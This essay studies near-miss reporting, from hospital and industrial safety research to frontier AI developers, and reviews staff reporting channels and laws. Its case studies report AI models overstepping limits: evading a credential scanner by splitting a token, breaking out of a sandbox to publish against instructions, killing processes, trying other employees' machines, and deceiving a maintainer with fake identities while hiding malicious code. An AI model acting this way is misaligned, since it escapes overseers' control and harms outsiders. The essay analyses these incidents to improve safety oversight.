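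Bridges also recommends holding managers accountable for reaching 15 near-miss reports per accident. This target gives managers a reason to hide accidents. A plant with ten accidents needs 150 near-miss reports, but only 75 if five of the accidents go unrecorded. Managers could also reach the target by counting more events as near misses. Bridges found that people at the same site often disagreed about the definition. In a typical class, about 30% thought that a relief valve opening to release pressure was not an incident, because it had worked as designed.

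The ratio of near misses to accidents is also unstable in a safe company. One oil company reached a ratio of 80, with roughly 500 near misses at about 20 small sites, which implies only about six accidents. One more accident would have cut the ratio to 71, and one fewer would have raised it to 100. The company couldn't investigate every near miss, so foremen and operators picked out the most instructive ones. It later retrained staff on the definition of a near miss, and the ratio fell to 25.

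Bonuses for low injury rates reward staff for not reporting. Bridges says they have stopped near-miss reporting in several instances, and recommends removing any link between bonuses and incident rates. Pressure not to report can also come from superiors. One plant manager had to go to headquarters to explain a sudden rise in reported incidents, even though a new reporting system was expected to cause one. The US Federal Railroad Administration, which Johnson quotes, concluded that many railway workers hid injuries or refused treatment that would have made an injury reportable, because they feared harassment from managers or discipline.

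Counts of recordable injuries are less reliable than they look, because workers may not report every injury. A company that starts rewarding near-miss reports while still paying bonuses for few injuries might see near-miss reports rise and recorded injuries fall without becoming any safer. To check whether injuries had really fallen, researchers would have to ask hospitals or insurers about them, or interview workers in confidence.

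### Testing the conditions one at a time

Researchers have seldom tested the five conditions separately, partly because organizations usually introduce several at once, as happened in Denmark. This makes sense for managers, who want the new system to work and don't much care which part is responsible.

Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, looked for studies that could separate the effect of a new system from changes that would have happened anyway, and found only four. One compared hospitals with and without a new reporting system and found a significant improvement in reporting. The other three tracked reporting over time, and only one found a significant improvement, which began after nine months. Parmelli and colleagues concluded that they could not give hospitals any practical advice.

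An earlier review, *Safety and risk management interventions in hospitals* (2009), found that every study of incident reporting it covered described positive effects. The stricter review is the better guide, because simple before-and-after comparisons of reporting cannot separate the effect of a new system from improvement that was already under way.

Newer work repeats some of these weaknesses. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* describes a hospital that introduced several changes together and then judged them by surveying staff and counting reports. Poku, Bayuo and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention to improve adverse event reporting in the emergency department*, plan to review studies of ways to increase reporting in emergency departments, but they will measure success by reporting. The randomized trial at Cedars-Sinai is an advance, though it also tests several changes together.

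The effects of these conditions are also hard to measure separately. Separating the collector from the employer does little if the collector passes on names, and personal feedback requires a way to reach the reporter. No organization is likely to threaten half its staff with punishment for what they report so that researchers can measure the difference.

Ease of reporting would be the simplest condition to test. A hospital group could give randomly chosen wards a shorter form and change nothing else. It could test feedback by sending personal replies to reports from some wards and only an acknowledgement to reports from the others. It could test indemnity by promising it to all its hospitals in stages, in random order, and comparing those that have the promise with those still waiting. Staff may take years to believe the promise, so a short trial could miss a real effect.

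Researchers would also have to measure the share of events that staff report. Auditors could do this by checking a sample of records without knowing which group a ward was in. Alternatively, researchers could plant harmless faults, such as a mislabelled box in a storeroom, and count how many of them staff report. The researchers would then know how many faults there were and would not need to assume that two sources were independent. But staff may readily report a mislabelled box and still hide their own mistakes.

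The effect of one condition may depend on the others. Hiding names might bring in many more reports where staff fear punishment but hardly any extra where they trust a promise of indemnity. Testing every combination of five conditions would take 32 groups, which is too many, so researchers would have to choose the few combinations that organizations are most likely to use.

Testing whether patients or workers are safer takes a much larger trial than testing whether reports increase. In very safe organizations, harm is too rare for counting it to reveal much, as Reason noted of airlines. Even where harm is more common, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall would need about 150 harmful events in the comparison group, and more if events cluster on particular wards. About 50 would be enough if the change halved the harm, but nobody has good evidence that any of the five conditions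 does that. A hospital group could probably collect enough events in a year or two, but most companies would have to run a trial jointly with others.

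## What should count as a near miss at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. If it wants staff to report near misses, it first has to tell them what a near miss is. The operators at the Dutch chemical plant trusted their reporting system but still left out slips they thought did not belong in it. In Sweden, injuries became less severe after workers learned to recognise critical incidents.

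AI companies have no ready-made definition of a near miss to adopt. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Their working definition of a near miss is much the same as aviation's, and they do not suggest it is ready to use as it stands.

### Where aviation's definition breaks down

When the United captain descended too early towards Dulles, everyone could agree that the accident would have been a crash into the hills. The chart gave a minimum height to check against, and the danger was over once the plane had landed. At an AI developer, there is often no agreement on what the accident would have been or where the safe limit was, and no clear point at which the danger ended.

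Some AI accidents would be obvious, such as a case Wei and Heim mention in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Others would be hard to recognise. Suppose a company releases a model that has learned to behave well only when it seems to be in a test, and nothing visibly goes wrong for a year. The company's safety researchers could reasonably disagree about whether an accident has already happened.

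There is also no agreed limit on how often a model may cheat on a task before it is unsafe to use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It found that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. A limit of zero would rule out all of these models.

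It can be unclear whether a developer has recovered from a training mistake, because the effects can stay in the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, often with the help of software, for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises what a model writes there, the model can learn to leave things out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did this several times by accident. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning.) Redwood Research warns that if developers use such a model to start off the reasoning of later ones, those could partly inherit the habit. The danger can therefore remain after engineers correct the training setup, even if the correction takes only an afternoon.

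### Three questions

Staff therefore need a test that works without an agreed accident, limit or recovery. Three questions can stand in for them:

1. What harm could this have led to?
2. Which safeguard stopped it, or which one was missing?
3. Would a colleague want to know?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small event that shows how to apply the questions. A model was working on a computer where every command had frozen. It then issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out and never ran.

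To answer the first question, the reporter has to name a specific harm and the steps that would have led to it. In this case there is only one step, and the harm is losing whatever was running on the machine. An answer that needs five more things to go wrong is probably too remote. The harm also has to follow from an event. If an engineer notices a monitoring gap that no model has exploited, Wei and Heim would call it a hazard. It is worth reporting, but it isn't a near miss because no event has occurred.

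The second question is how much protection was left. It takes the place of measuring how far an event went past a limit, such as the minimum height on the chart. No safeguard stopped the kill command, which apparently failed only because the machine had frozen. An event still counts as a near miss when a safeguard works, but many people in Bridges's safety classes did not count it when a relief valve did its job. Software that catches a model using a stolen password is a similar safeguard at an AI company, and engineers may dismiss its alerts because it worked.

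The third question matters most when an event seems to be over. The Dutch operators treated a slip as closed once they had corrected it, and a researcher who restarts the frozen machine and carries on might do the same. But a colleague who lets agents (models that act on their own over many steps) use shared machines would want to know what happened, and might restrict which processes the agents can kill.

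An event is a near miss if the reporter can credibly answer the first question and the harm they describe did not happen. Whether it is worth reporting depends on the answer to the third question. People who cannot answer the second should still report, because investigators are responsible for finding out what prevented the harm.

### Five classes of event

Few people will stop work to answer three questions about every odd thing they see. A list of the kinds of events that qualify would help them, and the hospitals in the inspector general's audit did not have one. Most near misses at an AI developer would fall into one or more of five classes.

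The first is surprising model behaviour. OpenAI asked a model to solve a problem, and the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately. It tried to recover these from the server that scored the problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. The possible harm was theft of confidential material. OpenAI does not say whether the model got the solutions. If it did, this was more than a near miss, but anyone who relies on that scanner would want to know about the attempt either way. A model that starts answering in verse is just as surprising, but it would not count as a near miss because there is no clear harm it could have caused.

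Training mistakes are human errors, such as putting test questions into the training data or rewarding the wrong thing. Learning about them depends most on voluntary reports because the engineer who made the mistake may be the only one who knows about it, like a captain who has misread a chart. These mistakes usually cause harm by leading the company to make a bad decision. Redwood Research points out that training against written reasoning gives the developer a misleading picture of its models. Staff might miss some misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. The company could then release a model it would otherwise have held back.

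Rushed, skipped or altered evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) can also be near misses. Suppose an engineer leaves out a third of the dangerous-capability tests to meet a release date, and nobody checks that the tests are complete. A colleague runs the missing tests a week after release, and the results are reassuring. This is a near miss because the release avoided harm only because the model happened to be safe. The good results make the incident easy to forget.

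An evaluation can also be too short even when everybody follows the procedure. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and was hard to test for in so little time. If a reviewer runs out of time, the company could learn from a report that its procedure may be too short.

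Failures of monitoring or containment are easier to recognise, because something got past a barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. A later assessment by Anthropic counts four incidents and explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Those four were not near misses, because the models got into other people's systems. If a model ran in the same faulty environment and never used the connection, that run was a near miss, although its transcript might look normal.

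When monitoring fails, staff may not be able to say what happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that recent incidents at several organizations had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored". An engineer who finds that the logging was off for a weekend cannot name a harm that nearly happened. The near-miss report should then describe what the agents could have done with the access they had.

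The last class of near miss is a departure from the company's safety framework, the document in which a developer commits to particular tests and safeguards as its models become more capable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses the model's risks in biological and other weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A team might give staff access to a new model before such an assessment was finished, or forget to switch on a promised safeguard for some users.

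Some departures are trivial, such as filing a form two days late, which could not have led to harm. But if three teams independently forget the same step, the framework is probably impractical, and only someone who sees all three reports can tell. This class also comes closest to whistleblowing. An engineer who reports forgetting a required test is reporting a near miss, but if she reports that an executive ordered her to skip it and hide the fact, she is whistleblowing.

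### The OpenAI model that published its own result

Three published events from 2026 show how the test applies to real cases. All were incidents, but it is harder to say which were also near misses.

OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods and let some of its staff use it. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions call for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked outside access, and then published its result.

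OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive world records cite it. The harm was small, and the submission arguably even helped the contest. Still, the model had published internal work against instructions, and the company could not take it back. Because the incident caused harm, it was not a near miss.

The same escape was a near miss for something worse. A model that can get through the sandbox to publish a training trick could publish passwords or confidential code the same way, if it had access to them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a second safeguard would have stopped that. A good report would record both the harm that happened and the worst harm that could credibly have followed. Otherwise, readers may take the escape less seriously because it did little harm.

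After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The missed actions included the kill command and a failed attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. Both count as near misses under the test, and the employees whose machines the model tried to enter would surely have wanted to know, despite the low severity.

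### Google's training mistake

Developers often penalise a model for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

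Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and mentioned 89 of those hacks in its reasoning. If hacks rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 by the end, of which it would mention 80. The number of unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would see slightly fewer hacks than before. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

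The mistake might have led Google to trust a model whose reasoning had become a poor guide to its behaviour. It was a near miss because the run was small and contributed to no production model, which prevented harm. It is unclear whether any safeguard would have caught the same mistake in a more important run. Google could measure the effect only because somebody knew that the mistake had happened. If the engineers had quietly fixed the setting, the run would have looked ordinary in the company's records.

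The accidents that Redwood Research describes at Anthropic are harder to classify because, as long as people use an affected model, nobody can say that the harm has been avoided. The company could record the mistake as a near miss and the model as a continuing hazard, and keep the report open until it retires the model.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, to see the most the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its own model, Mythos 5.

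In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

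UK AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents had been misbehaving on and off since 25 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

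The malicious code was therefore a near miss. It could have reached everyone who used the software if the maintainer had accepted it, but one person's caution prevented that. The deception was not a near miss, because the maintainer was in fact deceived. It wasted people's time and presumably made them somewhat less trusting of strangers who offer to help.

Organizations have described the harm differently. UK AISI writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm was caused but that this was "still a serious incident". Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists software developers, maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. The three accounts agree on the main facts but differ on whether being deceived by a machine counts as harm. An AI developer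 should settle that question in its own definition before such an incident happens, and it would be sensible to count deception as harm.

| What happened | Harm that was possible | What prevented it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model published its result | Disclosure of internal work | Nothing | Incident with minor harm |
| The same escape from the sandbox | A leak of more sensitive material | No known safeguard | Near miss |
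| OpenAI's model tried to kill every process | Loss of whatever was running | The machine had frozen | Near miss |
| Google's penalty reached the reasoning | Trust in a model that hides its shortcuts | The run was small and not for production | Near miss |
| Mythos 5 submitted malicious code | Harm to the software's users | Human vigilance | Near miss |
| Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer | Deception of outsiders | Nothing | Incident with minor harm |

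### How strange is strange enough?

Strange outputs are common at an AI developer. Suppose 1,000 of its staff work with agents and each sees two odd things a day. If the company asked them to report any unexpected behaviour, it would receive 2,000 reports every working day, more than three times as many as ASRS receives. Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold can flood the collector with reports of doubtful use. Staff would probably stop reporting long before reports reached 2,000 a day, once they realised that nobody could read them all.

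Software has to do most of the searching through records of what models do. When Anthropic looked for more cases like its four incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second scan by Claude, which found the same four and nothing else as severe. Even software can struggle with the volume. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, outside investigators had so much evidence that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. Staff reports are most useful for problems that no transcript records, such as a skipped test, a wrong setting or an alert that somebody switched off because it was annoying.

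A less obvious problem with a narrow rule is that it misses early warnings. If OpenAI had asked staff to report only successful escapes from a sandbox, they would have had nothing to report about the earlier models, which attempted the same kind of task, found no vulnerability and gave up on the public submission. The next model kept trying for an hour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model's failure to find a way out doesn't make the search acceptable, and that people who expect models to misbehave "have become numb". That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which took a useful model away from its own researchers, but the risk is real because each failed attempt makes the next one seem more normal.

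UK AISI reports, for example, that it had judged earlier generations of models safe to have internet access during these tests, and that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The old threshold could become dangerous without anyone breaking a rule.

A company could avoid some of this by asking for different amounts of detail:

| Event | What the company asks for |
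|---|---|
| A known oddity that no safeguard had to stop | Nothing from staff; software counts it |
| Behaviour the team has not seen before, or a familiar oddity that has become more frequent | A few lines |
| A safeguard failed, or only luck prevented harm | A full report |
| A person made a mistake in training, evaluation or monitoring that could have led to harm | A full report, even if the person has corrected it |

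Someone has to decide which oddities count as known, and a long list of them could make misbehaviour seem normal. The company could clear the list whenever it starts using a more capable model, so that staff look at each oddity afresh. This would bring in many short reports in the first weeks, when the people collecting reports would most want them.

Developers should also be careful about exempting simulated events on the grounds that no real person could be hurt. Mythos 5 often used this reasoning itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one agent reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently gave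 invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. An exemption for simulated events would remove these cases from the reports.

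People also use exemptions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches unless the data was encrypted. Companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI developer's staff have less reason to look for loopholes than a company facing bad publicity, but a tired engineer may still use one to avoid filling in a form.

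### What proposals for AI incident reporting cover

Most proposals for AI incident reporting concern what companies should tell governments. According to the updated version of Wei and Heim's paper, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China requires companies to report illegal content and to give users a way to report problems, but neither duty is aimed at near misses.

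The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss has no such result, so it falls outside the definition.

California's law, SB 53, goes slightly further. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This is effectively a very narrow category of near miss. It would not cover Google's training mistake or the attack on the open-source project, which was aimed at outsiders. OpenAI's token-splitting model comes closest, but it openly told the user what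 it was doing, and few people would call the risk catastrophic.

Companies also have to send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose more about this use, including the channels staff have for reporting incidents, the behaviours the company monitors, how it plans to respond to them, and how it reviews its practices after an incident. Outsiders could then tell whether a near-miss system existed, but not whether anybody used it or what it had found.

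Public databases accept a wider range of events. The AI Incident Database lists the UK AISI case as incident 1633, although the institute found no real-world harm. But these databases depend on submissions from the public, and most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They can include a near miss inside a company only if the company or someone who works there reveals it. As Axios notes, companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

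Wei and Heim deal with near misses most directly. They suggest that governments and industry bodies consider letting employees, users, outside experts and the public report them, either through a separate system or alongside reports of harm. Such systems are usually voluntary, and Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. They also want clear definitions and enough supporting detail, such as the exchange between the user and the AI system. They describe several ways used elsewhere to decide what should be reported, including inviting reports of any possible issue, listing reportable events, and setting thresholds by outcome, behaviour or breach of procedure, but conclude that it is unclear which would suit AI.

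Choosing a threshold is easier for a company's internal reports than for a law. A regulator that sets a vague threshold may have to argue with lawyers about whether a company should have reported, whereas a company that asks its staff for too much can thank the reporter and narrow its request. The company can therefore start with a list of the five classes, use the three questions for anything the list misses, and adjust both after reading the first few hundred reports. If it instead copied the EU's definition into its internal rules, it would have no reason to collect any of the near misses described here.

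## The reporting channels AI developers have today

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have policies for staff who want to raise a concern, but these are mainly for people who suspect that somebody has broken a rule. Suppose an engineer discovers that a setting she chose has penalised a model's written reasoning during training, as happened at Google. She corrects it in an afternoon, and nobody else has noticed. She has only made a mistake, so her case is not the kind these policies are mainly meant for.

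### What staff can use at five companies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies. Much of what outsiders know about the other three comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company | What staff may report | Who receives it | Retaliation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Possible breaches of its safety framework | A designated officer or another executive, plus a board member if the report is about that officer | Anthropic promises protection | Prompt investigation and quarterly updates to the board |
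| OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Managers, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous line | Forbidden | Acknowledgement within 7 days and an update within 30 |
| Google DeepMind | Breaches of Google's code of conduct and safety framework | Several channels named in the code | Forbidden | No published timetable |
| Meta | Breaches of law, company policy and its safety framework | Internal channels and an "integrity line" | Forbidden | No published timetable |
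| xAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished, though xAI states that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | Unpublished |

Anthropic's channel is the most precisely described. Staff can report possible noncompliance with its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), anonymously or under their own names. The officer who receives these reports also implements the RSP and approves decisions about developing and releasing models. A report could therefore embarrass the officer, which is presumably why staff can go instead to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. The RSP does not commit Anthropic to answering the reporter.

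AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI staff who want to flag risks, examined the reporting procedure when Anthropic first published it. Reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it. Unpublished internal policies cover other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic's revised version, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally about a potential breach, so someone unsure whether an event counts as one no longer has to start with an accusation.

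OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) invited staff to use whichever route they found most comfortable, including a 24-hour Integrity Line that accepts anonymous reports. The current version, from January 2026, lists AI safety concerns separately from misconduct. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said the policy covers credible safety concerns even when they involve no breach of a specific rule. Of the five kinds of concern the survey listed, OpenAI left out only one: misleading outsiders about what its models can do.

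Meta told the institute that it was developing another protocol for breaches of its safety framework and for serious dangers to the public. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will eventually go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer presumably also decides how fast Meta builds its models, so the protocol would fall short of the separation that Reason recommended.

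xAI is the most secretive. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), its reason for not publishing its policy was that the policy applies only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy is also mainly for its own staff. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

### Would a near miss fit?

None of these channels appears to be a near-miss system, but the engineer with the wrong setting could probably use some of them. At OpenAI she could describe her mistake as an AI safety concern, and at Anthropic she could ask informally whether it breached the RSP.

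The companies promise not to retaliate against staff for making a report, but this does not give staff indemnity for the mistakes they report. A manager could give the engineer a poor review for the mistake and still keep the promise, as long as the review did not punish her for speaking up. Several policies also protect honest mistakes, but only those of a reporter who accuses someone in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The contents page of OpenAI's policy lists sections on misconduct, safety concerns, retaliation and confidentiality, but none on the reporter's own errors.

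Anthropic commits to corrective action if it substantiates a report, which for this channel means finding that somebody departed from the RSP. An accident in training may break no commitment, so the company could close the case as unsubstantiated even though the engineer on the next project might make the same mistake.

Companies probably learn about many near misses through informal conversation. OpenAI encourages staff to raise concerns through "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible", and engineers at any of these companies can post a problem in a chat channel or mention it at a meeting. This works best for problems that nobody is embarrassed about, and nobody may be collecting the reports and looking for patterns.

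Company policies also rarely create rights that staff can enforce, according to AIWI, because American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss people at will. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally bring more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because the share would also be high if most people told their employer first.

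### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give "covered employees" an internal process for reporting anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

A covered employee can use the process if she believes in good faith that the company has violated the law on frontier AI, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

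The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

The promised monthly update is more feedback than pilots get from NASA, but the company has to send it to somebody it cannot identify. The Future of Life Institute looked for systems that let anonymous reporters and investigators exchange messages, and gave Anthropic full marks and the other four companies none. A zero may only mean that the company has published nothing about such a system.

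Most near misses would still not qualify. The engineer with the wrong setting may not be a covered employee, since her job is to train models. Even if she is, a corrected mistake in a small training run would hardly count as a substantial danger of mass casualties. The law requires a channel for warnings about disasters, and companies can comply without hearing about the small mistakes that come before one.

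SB 53 could even discourage some reports. It sets fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own safety frameworks, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A report that a team forgot a promised test is useful to the company's safety staff, but it is also written evidence of a possible violation.

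The law separately bans retaliation against covered employees who report these dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to address them. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions.

### The European rules

The EU has separate rules for reporting by companies and by their staff. Companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the authorities. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed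 only its safety chapter, and Meta declined.

The Code comes closer to addressing near misses in Measure 8.3, which gives examples of a healthy risk culture. One example is telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, such as by publishing it. Others are anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that staff actively use. A company can meet the measure in other ways, but the examples direct attention to whether staff use a channel, which a written policy can't show.

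Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, whereas California requires companies to accept them.

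The directive protects a wider range of people than SB 53 and does not require a danger of catastrophe, but it too concerns breaches of the law. It forbids punishing the engineer for making a report but does not excuse the mistake she describes in it.

### How outsiders scored the companies

Stelling and Murray work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In December 2025 they and their colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

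The criteria include speak-up culture, under risk culture, which is one of six parts of risk governance. The gap between the median company (20%) and the best practice in the group (75%) was wider in governance than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still new. That makes the low scores harder to excuse, since a company can set up a reporting channel for its staff without new research.

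The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Many frameworks therefore name no obvious recipient for reports outside the teams that build the models. However, the study measures only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, examined whistleblowing policies in much more detail. It rated nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, based on international standards and some additions for AI. The institute gave no points where it found no information. These are the scores for the five companies in the table above:

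| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three companies are too close to rank with any confidence, and their strengths differ. Anthropic got full marks for protecting people who report AI risks but none for acknowledging reports within seven days or giving feedback within three months. OpenAI was the only company to get full marks for both deadlines. The institute also gave Anthropic no marks for having a separate route for complaints about senior executives. That seems slightly harsh, because reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's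 conduct go to a board member, though this covers only one person.

The row of near-zeros is the most worrying for a reporting system. No company showed that it measures how well its channel works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how satisfied reporters are. Only Meta got any marks for training staff to use the system. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI gives no figures and was campaigning for companies to publish these policies, but its claim is plausible if companies don't train staff on them or ask staff about them.

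These scores counted toward a broader grade for governance and accountability, along with each company's legal structure and how it had treated people who spoke up. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. Their average grades were B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C− for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, so it is unclear from the grades how much the reporting channels contributed.

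The institute also describes good practice as having at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. Its evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey. Most of the nurses in Sichuan did not expect a fair response to errors, so a company that surveyed its staff might get an unfavorable result.

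### Contracts that discouraged criticism

Inviting staff to raise concerns does little if their contracts forbid it. In 2024, former OpenAI employees objected to agreements that barred them from criticising the company, saying they could lose their shares if they refused to sign. That June, the dispute led to a public campaign in which AI workers demanded a "right to warn". In July, whistleblowers wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

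After these revelations, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. It notes that staff have the right to report to government agencies, including the SEC. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other, and that its confidentiality clauses exempt reports to regulators and reports within the company.

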